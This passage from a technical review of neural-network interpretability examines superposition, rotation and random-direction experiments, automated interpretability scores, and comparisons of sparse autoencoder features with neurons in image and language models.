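The toy models also sometimes merged two features into one direction, which made the direction itself polysemantic. When two features, a and b, usually occurred together and there was room for only one, the networks of Elhage and colleagues stored (a + b)/√2 and dropped the difference between them. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind found that two important and frequent features could end up with nearly the same weight in one dimension even when they were unrelated.

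Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. Shi and colleagues report work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks that have at least as many neurons as features, so that every feature could have a neuron of its own. The random weights at the start of training can happen to favour the same neuron for several features. Pressure towards sparse activations, or noise during training, can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues proved that this happens in simplified settings and also saw it in trained models. They call it incidental polysemanticity. (Ivanov and colleagues use a similar phrase, "incidental interference", for something else: unrelated features that share dimensions because they rarely occur together, which is ordinary superposition.)

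Because polysemanticity can be incidental, a network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Widening the network would reduce superposition, but would not necessarily separate features that landed on the same neuron by chance.

### What the theory leaves open

The toy models prove that ordinary training can store features between neurons. Elhage and colleagues chose the features and could read each one's direction from the weights, so they could call superposition the "ground truth" of these models rather than just a convenient description. They also built in the conditions that favour superposition by making the features sparse and more numerous than the dimensions. Whether a particular language model meets these conditions has to be tested empirically.

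Elhage and colleagues' best evidence about real networks was that their toy models matched earlier observations. Real layers often contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, which detect more complex and therefore rarer things. In transformers, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because they distinguish many rare meanings of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German. These patterns fit superposition, but other causes could produce polysemantic neurons in the same places. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

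Gurnee and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence. In the early layers of language models, they found neurons that responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from other combinations of the same tokens, as expected if a feature is spread over several neurons. The researchers did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons, which superposition in the strict sense requires.

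The theory gives even less assurance about what an autoencoder finds. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and the autoencoder will fill it whether or not the network has that many features. The paper introducing Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, acknowledges that many of the autoencoders' features probably overlap, and that finding 30 million of them would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

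## Experiments with rotated and random directions

Before sparse autoencoders became common, several groups tested whether neurons are easier to interpret than random directions in the same layer. Neurons should be easier if training lines features up with the neuron axes, but not if features can lie anywhere in the space.

Most of these experiments, which date from 2013 to 2023, used convolutional networks that classify images. A convolutional layer uses the same weights to compute an activation vector at each position in an image. Each coordinate of these vectors is a neuron, which the papers often call a unit, channel or filter.

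### Looking at the top examples

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for something they share. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked whether this works any better for neurons than for random directions. If h(x) is a layer's activation vector on image x, the top images for a neuron are those with the largest h(x) · e_i, where e_i is the neuron's axis. They replaced e_i with a random vector v and collected the images with the largest h(x) · v.

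Szegedy and colleagues compared neurons with random directions in two networks, a convolutional network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. For each neuron or direction, they looked for the images that activated it most strongly, using images the network had not trained on. In the digit network, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the groups of photographs also looked meaningful for both neurons and random directions. The researchers concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in individual neurons.

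"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) offers thin evidence for its broad conclusion that individual neurons are no more interpretable than random directions. Szegedy et al. judged the images by eye, printed only a few groups of them and reported no counts. They also did not say which layer of AlexNet they used.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that a neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, can appear to encode a single, simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The same was true of directions that combine several neurons.

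Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They attribute it partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to the narrow slice of possible English sentences that any common text collection covers.

An invented example shows how both causes work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and places pictures of dogs near (4, 1) and pictures of cars near (1, 4). The direction (0.8, 0.6) has a value of about 3.8 on dogs and 3.2 on cars, so it barely distinguishes them. But if the pictures within each group vary little, its top examples will all be dogs. In a collection without dogs, they will all be cars. The first neuron, with values of about 4 and 1, separates the groups much better, yet its top examples are also all dogs. When similar inputs have similar activation vectors, the inputs furthest along almost any direction will be close to each other, so the top examples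 can look coherent.

Top examples are therefore weak evidence that a neuron or direction is monosemantic. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) made a similar criticism of research on image classifiers. They argued that extreme activations favour cases that are easy to interpret, and that an explanation of a neuron should account for its whole range of activations.

### Counting labelled concepts

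Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual judgement with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. The neuron's active region in an image is the area above this level, scaled up to the size of the image. They then compared the active region M with the region L that carries a given label:

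IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M or L or both)

where both counts are totals over the whole collection, leaving out images with no labels of the relevant category. IoU stands for "intersection over union". It is 1 if the regions match perfectly and 0 if they never overlap. A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if its IoU is above 0.04.

This is a low bar, because two regions of the same size need to share only about 8% of their pixels, so most of the neuron's active region could lie outside the concept. But a low score does not always mean poor specificity. Because the active region covers only 0.5% of positions, a neuron that was active only on a concept covering 5% of them could score at most 0.1. The measure also ignores any other concepts a neuron detects and misses concepts that Broden does not label. It therefore tests whether a neuron matches some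 known concept, which is not quite the same as whether the neuron is monosemantic. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

They applied the score to the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They set out two hypotheses. If interpretable concepts appear in most directions, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, rotating the axes should change which concepts the layer's coordinates match but not how many. If training favours the neuron axes, rotation should reduce the number.

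After a random rotation, the coordinates matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original axes did. Bau and colleagues also tried a series of partial rotations, and the number of matched concepts decreased as the rotation grew.

The rotation removed no information, because later layers can undo it, as they can in the residual stream. If h is the original activation vector, Q is the rotation matrix and g is the rest of the network, a new network can compute g(Qᵀr) from the rotated vector r = Qh and always produce the same output as g(h). Two networks can therefore classify every image identically even though one has far more interpretable neurons than the other.

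In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues checked that a network can also learn from rotated activations. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the layers above from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the number of concepts fell in both.

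The extended version illustrates why Szegedy and colleagues had seen no difference. For each of five concepts, it compares the best single neuron with the best rotated direction. The top images for the rotated "head" detector look so consistent that someone looking only at top images would have called it as good as the neuron, but its IoU over the whole collection is lower.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, compared the effects of removing single neurons and random directions, rather than what each responds to. Removing an AlexNet neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. To remove a random direction, they rotated the activations, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated back. In both AlexNet and a newer network,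 ResNet18, removing a neuron typically did more damage to its worst-affected class than removing a random direction did, so neurons in these layers were also more specialised in their effects.

### Why the layer matters

In *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article on the image classifier GoogLeNet, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that their experience fitted both sets of results, since random directions often seemed interpretable but less often than neurons. The article gives no counts, and the random directions it illustrates were hand-picked because they were interpretable.

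The difference between a weak test and a stronger one explains much of the disagreement, but the results also depend on the layer. A rotation should make neurons harder to interpret only if the layer has a privileged basis. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of axes a nonlinearity allows. They looked for matrices A that one can apply before the nonlinearity and replace with some other matrix B after it:

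ReLU(Ah) = B · ReLU(h) for every h

For ReLU, the only such invertible matrices are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number. Without a nonlinearity, any invertible matrix works, including any rotation.

They confirmed this on a small image classifier by changing the axes just before a ReLU, freezing the layers up to that point and retraining the rest. The network lost much more accuracy when the axes were randomly rotated than when they were randomly reordered and rescaled. Rotation had done little harm to the retrained AlexNet because it came after the ReLU, where the next layer can undo it.

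Godfrey and colleagues then repeated the Network Dissection test on three networks trained on ImageNet. Each has a residual stream, but only the standard ResNet-50 applies a ReLU to the stream after every block.

| Network | ReLU on the residual stream? | Share of interpretable coordinates as rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Falls |
| ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU | No | Stays level |
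| ConvNeXt | No | Rises |

The two versions of ResNet-50 provide the cleanest comparison because they differ mainly in the ReLU. Neurons were more interpretable than random directions only when the ReLU was present. The networks without it also had far fewer interpretable coordinates on any axes, so removing the ReLU did not make random directions as interpretable as neurons are with it. The ConvNeXt result is harder to explain. Rotation should make no difference without a privileged basis, but random directions were more interpretable than the original coordinates.

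The illusion in BERT is compatible with all of these results, because neurons and other directions can both look simpler than they are, whether or not one kind is more interpretable than the other.

In the MIT master's thesis *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) tested how well single directions in the residual stream of GPT-2 medium could detect linguistic properties of a token. One set of candidate directions consisted of the stream's own coordinates. Another consisted of the input weights of the MLP neurons, since each neuron reads the stream along one direction before applying its nonlinearity. For each property, Kearney picked the best direction in each set using half of the data and tested it on the other half, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

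The MLP neurons' directions did better on most properties. At one point in layer 5, the best of them detected whether a token was a repeat with 94% accuracy, against 62% for the best coordinate. The gap was much smaller for detecting whether a token was third from last in its sentence, at 64% against 61%. The comparison favored MLP neurons because there are about four times as many of them as coordinates. Kearney did not include random directions. The neurons' output weights usually came second, although no nonlinearity acts on those directions. Still, the thesis shows that the result depends heavily on which neurons a study uses. An MLP neuron corresponds to a direction in the residual stream that training has selected and that is not aligned with the basis.

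Elhage and colleagues warned that neurons may not be interpretable even in a layer with a privileged basis. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained AlexNet with a random half of the fifth layer's neurons switched off in each batch, far fewer of that layer's neurons matched a concept. In the extended Network Dissection study, batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, also reduced the number of concepts that neurons matched, without lowering accuracy. Zhou, Bau and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

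### Random directions and chosen directions

Neurons may not be the best directions in a layer, even where they clearly beat random ones. A random direction of length 1 in a 256-neuron layer typically has a weight of about 1/16 on each neuron. Suppose the layer represents "this image contains a dog" along a direction with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two neurons and 0 on the rest. The feature's overlap is 1 with its own direction, 0.8 with the better of the two neurons, and typically about 0.06 with a random direction. A rotation test compares the 0.8 with the 0.06 and is extremely unlikely to include the feature's own direction.

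Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in *Feature Visualization* that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether particularly meaningful ones existed.

Fong and Vedaldi showed that labels can be used to find directions that represent concepts. Using the labelled dataset Broden, they trained a separate set of weights for each concept to combine all the neurons in a layer, then compared the combination with the best single neuron on held-out images. On average, the combinations were better at marking the pixels that belong to a concept and at detecting whether an image contains it. For some colours, they were up to four times as good. The comparison included AlexNet's fifth layer, where Bau and colleagues had found that neurons did much better than random directions. In that layer, detection accuracy levelled off at about 15 combined neurons for scenes and by 50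 for most other kinds of concept.

Fong and Vedaldi fitted each combination of neurons using hundreds of adjustable weights and labelled examples of the target concept, so the combinations unsurprisingly outperformed single neurons. In the pixel-marking task, they also reduced each neuron to on or off before combining, so those combinations are not strictly directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds its directions from the activations alone, without labels. The early experiments are therefore compatible with SAE features being more interpretable than neurons, but cannot show that they are. Showing this requires a direct comparison of SAE features with neurons, in which random directions can serve as an additional baseline and SAEs trained on random networks as a further control.

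## Ratings of learned directions and neurons by people and language models

Four studies have compared learned directions with neurons by testing how well people or language models can describe a direction or neuron, or recognise what it responds to. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues used small language models. Templeton and colleagues made the same comparison in a commercial model. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested hundreds of people on image classifiers. Reports that learned directions are monosemantic rest largely on these studies, which differ in the neurons and judges they chose.

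| Study | Network | Learned directions | Neurons used as the baseline | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | SAE features, mainly in the residual stream | Residual stream coordinates (MLP activations in an appendix) | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | SAE features in the MLP activations | MLP activations of the same layer | One author; Claude 2 |
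| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | SAE features in the residual stream | MLP neurons in earlier layers | The researchers; Claude 3 Opus |
| Colin and colleagues | ResNet50 and VGG16 | Directions from matrix factorisation | Neurons of the same layers, which feed or follow a ReLU | 392 people online |

### The automated interpretability score

Rating thousands of units by hand takes too long, so the three language model studies rely partly on an automated score. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced it to study the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. It measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activations from a written description of that unit. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

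1. They run the network on a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, record the unit's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They find the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, which writes a description of what the unit responds to.
3. They give the description to GPT-3.5, which predicts the unit's activation on every token of ten other fragments. Five of these contain strong activations and five come from a random selection.
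4. They compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over these 640 tokens. This is the score.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means that the description did not help predict the activations.

Step 3 mixes fragments as a compromise, because many units are active so rarely that a small random sample would contain almost no strong activations to predict. Researchers call a score based on this mixture "top-and-random" and one based only on random fragments "random-only".

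Bills and colleagues also had a more direct test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe in a set of class notes. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures the effect on the network's output:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

D(predicted) is the average difference between the network's normal output and its output when the neuron's activations are replaced with the predicted ones. D(average) is the same difference when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. The ablation score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. Because this test takes a lot of computation, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

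According to OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the vast majority of the descriptions for GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, and only about 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. A low score does not prove that a neuron is polysemantic because, as OpenAI notes, the neuron could represent a single concept that people have no word for.

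Bills and colleagues then looked for directions in layer 10 that would score well. They started from random directions and alternated between writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit predictions made from that description. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This result provides little evidence about monosemanticity, because the search optimised for that score.

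A high score does not prove that a unit is monosemantic either. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five SAE features from one of their autoencoders, in arbitrary order:

| GPT-4's description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of personal names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
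| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The highest-scoring feature has a description that combines unrelated things. Any description that predicts activations well gets a high score, including an accurate list of several concepts.

It can also give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for this kind of work, gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose one "stop" in five follows one of these words, and the feature is either on or off. The description "the word 'stop'" would predict every activation, but four in five of its predictions would be wrong. Over ordinary text, the correlation between those predictions and the feature's activations would be about √0.2, or 0.45. In a test made up of the feature's strongest fragments and a few random ones, nearly every "stop" follows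 "don't" or "won't", so the same description would score close to 1.

An explanation that scores well can still be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats each GPT-4 description of a GPT-2 XL neuron as a claim that the neuron is active on all text about a concept and on no other text. By this standard, even the most confident descriptions had high error rates.

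### Comparisons in the residual stream

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 units of each of five kinds: SAE features, the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), and directions found by independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds directions along which the activations vary most, while ICA finds those along which their distribution is least like a bell curve.

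In the early layers, SAE features had much higher average scores than any of the alternatives. The advantage shrank in later layers. ICA scored about as well in layer 4, and the SAE features were barely ahead in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues ran ICA on less data, only about four million activation vectors, because it was slow.

Autoencoders may work less well in later layers, but the score may also be less reliable there. Features in those layers may be more complex, and their effect on the output may explain them better than the text that activates them, but GPT-4 received no information about the output when it wrote its descriptions. Language models at the time also sometimes missed patterns that depended on the previous or next token.

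The residual stream's coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, as expected for a space without a privileged basis. So higher interpretability ratings for SAE features than for these coordinates don't show that the features are more interpretable than MLP neurons.

Dictionary size had little effect on the scores. SAE features scored similarly even when the autoencoder had fewer features than the residual stream had dimensions, although these small dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately. A better choice of axes could therefore be enough to produce the higher scores, so they are not evidence of superposition.

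### Comparisons with MLP neurons

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues apply the same method to MLP activations, which have a privileged basis. They describe the results as mixed. Many SAE features were still more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were "dead", meaning they were not active on any of the text. Outside the early layers, a dictionary with twice as many features as the layer had neurons might have fewer than half of them active enough to score, and so fewer usable features than there were neurons.

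Bricken and colleagues reduced this problem by resetting dead features during training, and their study provides a more thorough comparison in the same kind of layer. Their main evidence is a blind rating. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated SAE features and neurons without knowing which were which. For each unit, he formed a hypothesis about what it represented and then gave up to 14 points:

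- 3 for his confidence in the hypothesis
- 5 for how well the most active tokens fitted it
- 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the unit made the network more likely to predict
- 3 for how specific the hypothesis was.

Bricken and colleagues avoided the weakness of judging units by their top examples. They divided each unit's activations into 11 evenly spaced ranges, from barely active to the maximum, and sampled from all of them. Jermyn rated each range separately against his hypothesis for the whole unit.

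One rater scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis, and the researchers considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap this large, even though several ranges often came from the same unit. The greater weakness is that one person, who had helped write the scoring rules and had a stake in the result, gave all the ratings. Blinding prevents deliberate favouritism but doesn't show whether other people would have given similar ratings.

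The researchers had also excluded 168 dead features and 292 active on fewer than one token in a million, together about 11% of the dictionary. They found almost none of the very rare features interpretable. The excluded features were too few to explain the difference in medians, even if all of them had scored 0.

Bricken and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude 2 as the judge. Claude wrote a description of each unit from 49 examples and used it to predict activations on 60 others, about half of which came from across the unit's range of activity. SAE features again scored significantly higher than neurons.

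Claude also used the same descriptions to predict each unit's effect on the output. For each unit, Claude received 100 tokens, half that the unit makes more likely to come next and half random. It judged from the description whether each token would plausibly follow. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for SAE features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The medians were further apart, at 74% and 53%.

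This test complements the ratings because the autoencoder's training doesn't reward finding directions with a coherent effect on the output. The test isn't entirely separate from the descriptions, because Claude wrote them after seeing each unit's ten most strongly promoted tokens, but the researchers left those tokens out of the test.

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each feature and neuron, then predicted its activations from that description. The predictions were significantly more accurate for the SAE features on average. Claude 3 Opus also rated how well the activating text matched each description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). By this measure, SAE features were more specific than neurons in the preceding layer. The researchers inspected 50 of each by hand and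 found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

Comparing learned directions in the residual stream with MLP neurons changes the location as well as the type of unit. The residual stream combines the output of all earlier layers, whereas an MLP neuron belongs to one layer and may compute an intermediate step that is harder to describe. The one-layer study does not have this problem, because its SAE features and neurons describe the same activation vectors.

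### Features with no matching neuron

Bricken and colleagues searched for the MLP neuron with the most similar activity to the Arabic-script feature, and did the same for three other features, which respond to DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64 (a way of writing data as ordinary letters and digits). The researchers could detect all four concepts automatically. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and looked for each feature there.

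| SAE feature | Correlation with automatic test for the concept | Correlation with closest feature in the second model | Most similar neuron in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Responds to a mixture of non-English languages |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 | Rarely active on DNA |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 | Same neuron as for Arabic |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | Also responds to code, HTML and parts of web addresses |

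The Arabic and Hebrew features have the same closest neuron, as expected if that neuron combines several languages and the autoencoder separates them. The second model's Arabic feature was even more specific at low activations. A new random start would give the neurons different roles, so the close matches suggest that the autoencoder found something both models learned from the text.

Some of the lower correlations in the first column are due to the automatic tests rather than the features. The base64 test also responded to hexadecimal strings, for which the autoencoder had a different feature. The DNA test missed sequences that contained spaces or punctuation, but the DNA feature was active on them.

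The researchers also tested the Arabic feature on text unrelated to Arabic. They gave the model a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, fixed the feature at its highest observed value, and looked at how the continuation changed. Such interventions test what a feature does, and the features' effects matched their descriptions.

Neel Nanda replicated the main results in another one-layer model. In a comment published with the paper, he reports that 4% of the SAE features were well explained by a single neuron and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The other 92% had weights spread over many neurons. But more than half of his features were very rarely active, and nearly all of these detected the same direction, which he could not interpret.

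Templeton and colleagues also compared a random sample of SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet with every MLP neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, and the content of the best-matching neuron almost never resembled the feature's.

A low correlation between a neuron and a feature shows that they are different units, but the neuron may still respond to the feature's concept. Suppose a feature is on for one token in 10,000, and a neuron is on for all of those tokens and nearly half of all others. If both are simply on or off, their correlation is only about 0.01. A researcher therefore needs the ratings as well as the correlations to show that the neurons are less interpretable than the features.

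### How sparsity affects the scores

SAE features are sparse because the training objective penalises activity. In the random examples that Bricken and colleagues used for scoring, an average of 88% of a feature's activations were zero, compared with 54% of a neuron's. The difference is larger in ordinary text, where their features were typically active on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens.

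How often a unit is active can make its automated score too high or too low. When half of the test consists of the fragments that activate a unit most strongly, a sparse unit is relatively easy to predict. Bricken and colleagues point out that the test then mostly measures whether the judge can tell large activations from zero. For a neuron that is active on half of all tokens, the judge also has to predict many intermediate values.

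Random text has the opposite effect. Suppose a unit is either on or off, and a description predicts every activation correctly but also wrongly predicts activity on one in 1,000 of the tokens where the unit is off. If the unit is on for 46% of tokens, the correlation between predicted and actual activity is 0.999. If it is on for one token in 10,000, wrong predictions of activity outnumber correct ones by ten to one, and the correlation falls to about 0.30.

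Bricken and colleagues also reweighted their test so that each activation counted in proportion to how often it occurs in ordinary text. Many SAE features then scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. The researchers call this weighting principled but object that it penalises even tiny false-alarm rates and favours descriptions that mainly explain when a feature is inactive.

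Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives on random fragments, especially in early layers, although all the scores were much lower. This is compatible with the result from the one-layer model because they used only random fragments in which the unit's activation varied, so each contained something to predict. A typical SAE feature is inactive throughout most random text.

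The size of the advantage in the automated scores therefore depends on how researchers sample the text. The blind ratings and the output test are more reliable on this point, since neither uses a correlation that changes with how often a unit is active.

Sparsity may also make a unit easier to describe for a less artificial reason. A rarely active unit can represent something narrow, and a large dictionary has room for many such units. Cunningham and colleagues found separate SAE features for apostrophes in different contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't". One of the larger dictionaries for the one-layer model had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the". Each may be monosemantic, but someone who wants to understand how the model handles "the" has to study all of them.

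Another advantage of neurons, which ratings of single units don't measure, is that together they describe a layer completely. The SAE features that received high ratings come from autoencoders that leave out part of the layer's activity. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with their autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. For layer 2 of Pythia-70M, Cunningham and colleagues found that substituting the reconstruction raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, from 25 to 40.

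### Tests with human participants

Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people through an online platform, of whom 392 completed the experiments successfully. They chose 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, spread over many layers. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did not, and had to decide which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time. People should do better when a unit's top images share one clear pattern.

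The study learned its directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, not an SAE. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most and recorded the activations of its whole layer on those images. They expressed these activations as sums of ten directions and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. The method can only add directions, not subtract them, and no direction can have a negative weight on a neuron. It therefore could not have found the Arabic-script feature, whose three largest weights are negative. Colin and colleagues see the restriction as an advantage, because activations after a ReLU are never negative and an autoencoder can learn directions that point outside the space those activations occupy.

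Their first experiment showed that people could sometimes choose correctly without recognising any pattern. If the strongly activating images showed many kinds of object and the contrasting images all showed monkeys, a participant could reject the new monkey image. For the other two experiments, the researchers chose contrasting images from the same or related categories.

| Experiment | Accuracy with neurons | Accuracy with learned directions |
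|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original contrast images | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, contrast images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrast images from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant but modest. If people guessed whenever they did not recognise the pattern, then in the second experiment they recognised it in about 52% of trials with neurons and 70% of trials with learned directions. By this measure the typical neuron is far from meaningless, whereas neurons in the one-layer language model had a median rating of 0.

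The difference may come partly from the networks and partly from the images. Colin and colleagues tested only strong activations, which can make a polysemantic unit look coherent. A test across the whole range of activity might have found a larger gap. The way units were matched also limits the result, because every direction came from the top images of one neuron. The experiments show that separating the patterns within a neuron's response makes them easier to recognise but, as the researchers acknowledge, they don't measure how interpretable a typical direction would be in a dictionary for the whole layer.

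The matching rules out one alternative explanation, that the directions were easy to recognise but irrelevant to the classifier's decisions. Colin and colleagues estimated how sensitive the decisions were to each unit and found no significant difference between the directions and their matching neurons in ResNet50. In VGG16, the directions were slightly more important.

The advantage of learned directions over neurons grew with depth. In both networks, people recognised directions from deeper layers more easily, with correlations between depth and accuracy of 0.35 and 0.38. For neurons, the correlations were weaker and not significant. Cunningham and colleagues found the reverse in language models, where the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether the networks, the methods or the judges explain the different results.

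People did about equally well with neurons from ResNet50 and VGG16, but significantly better with ResNet50's directions than with VGG16's. ResNet50's directions were also spread over more neurons. Their average alignment was 0.40, compared with 0.45 for VGG16, on a scale where 1 means that a direction lies along a single neuron's axis. Colin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of greater superposition in ResNet50. In the abstract listed with the journal version, Colin and colleagues (2026) call its representations only "potentially more superposed". This caution is justified because rotating the features would also spread them over several neurons, even without superposition.

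In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a later study of larger vision models, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) added a harder task, in which people must predict where in a new image a feature will be active. This requires more than a general sense of which images belong together.

### Better descriptions of neurons

All the automated comparisons depend on the quality of the descriptions, and a poor description can make an interpretable unit look uninterpretable. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to improve neuron descriptions in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about five cents per neuron.

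Researchers generated many candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations on other text. For one neuron that responds to fragments such as "ab" and "LAB", a description that listed these fragments scored 0.86, while four other candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.28. Someone who had generated only one description could easily have concluded that the neuron was uninterpretable.

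Choi and colleagues also described the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately. The MLP neurons in this model multiply two numbers, so their activations can have either sign. One neuron activates most negatively on text about the Pacific Northwest and most positively on phrases such as "eastern sierra" and "east coast". Treating the two signs as separate units removes one source of polysemanticity without learning any directions.

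On a sample of neurons that people had also described, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The 0.61 is not comparable with the much lower 0.147 that Bills and colleagues reported for layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, because the networks are different and Choi and colleagues trained a new model to predict the activations. Their test also used 20 strongly activating passages for every five random ones, so a polysemantic neuron whose strongest activations all concern one topic could score well. They acknowledge that the descriptions may not cover weaker activations, on which some of the model's behaviour depends.

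Their results still weaken any conclusion about neurons that relies on a single description per unit, including conclusions drawn from the scores of Cunningham and colleagues. Better descriptions might also raise the scores of SAE features. To find out how much of the gap would remain, researchers would have to make the same number of attempts to describe each neuron and each feature, then test the descriptions over the unit's whole range of activity.

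## Control experiments on what the ratings measure

A high rating means that someone can describe when an SAE feature is active. The pattern they describe may come from something the network learned, from the text, or from the autoencoder, whose training favours rarely active units. Researchers have tried to separate these sources by changing the network's weights, the autoencoder's random starting point, the amount of training data or the size of the dictionary, one at a time.

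### SAEs trained on random networks

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer, which destroyed what it had learned in training. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled network. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find descriptions of them that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a network's activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

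Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a larger version of this test. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using several versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- the model with random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones, either with or without its original token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
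- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent embedding.

For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote descriptions of 100 features. It then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

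In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. The control shows that the random networks' scores come from regularity in the input. A token normally enters the network as the same vector each time, and random layers preserve enough of this regularity for an SAE to find it.

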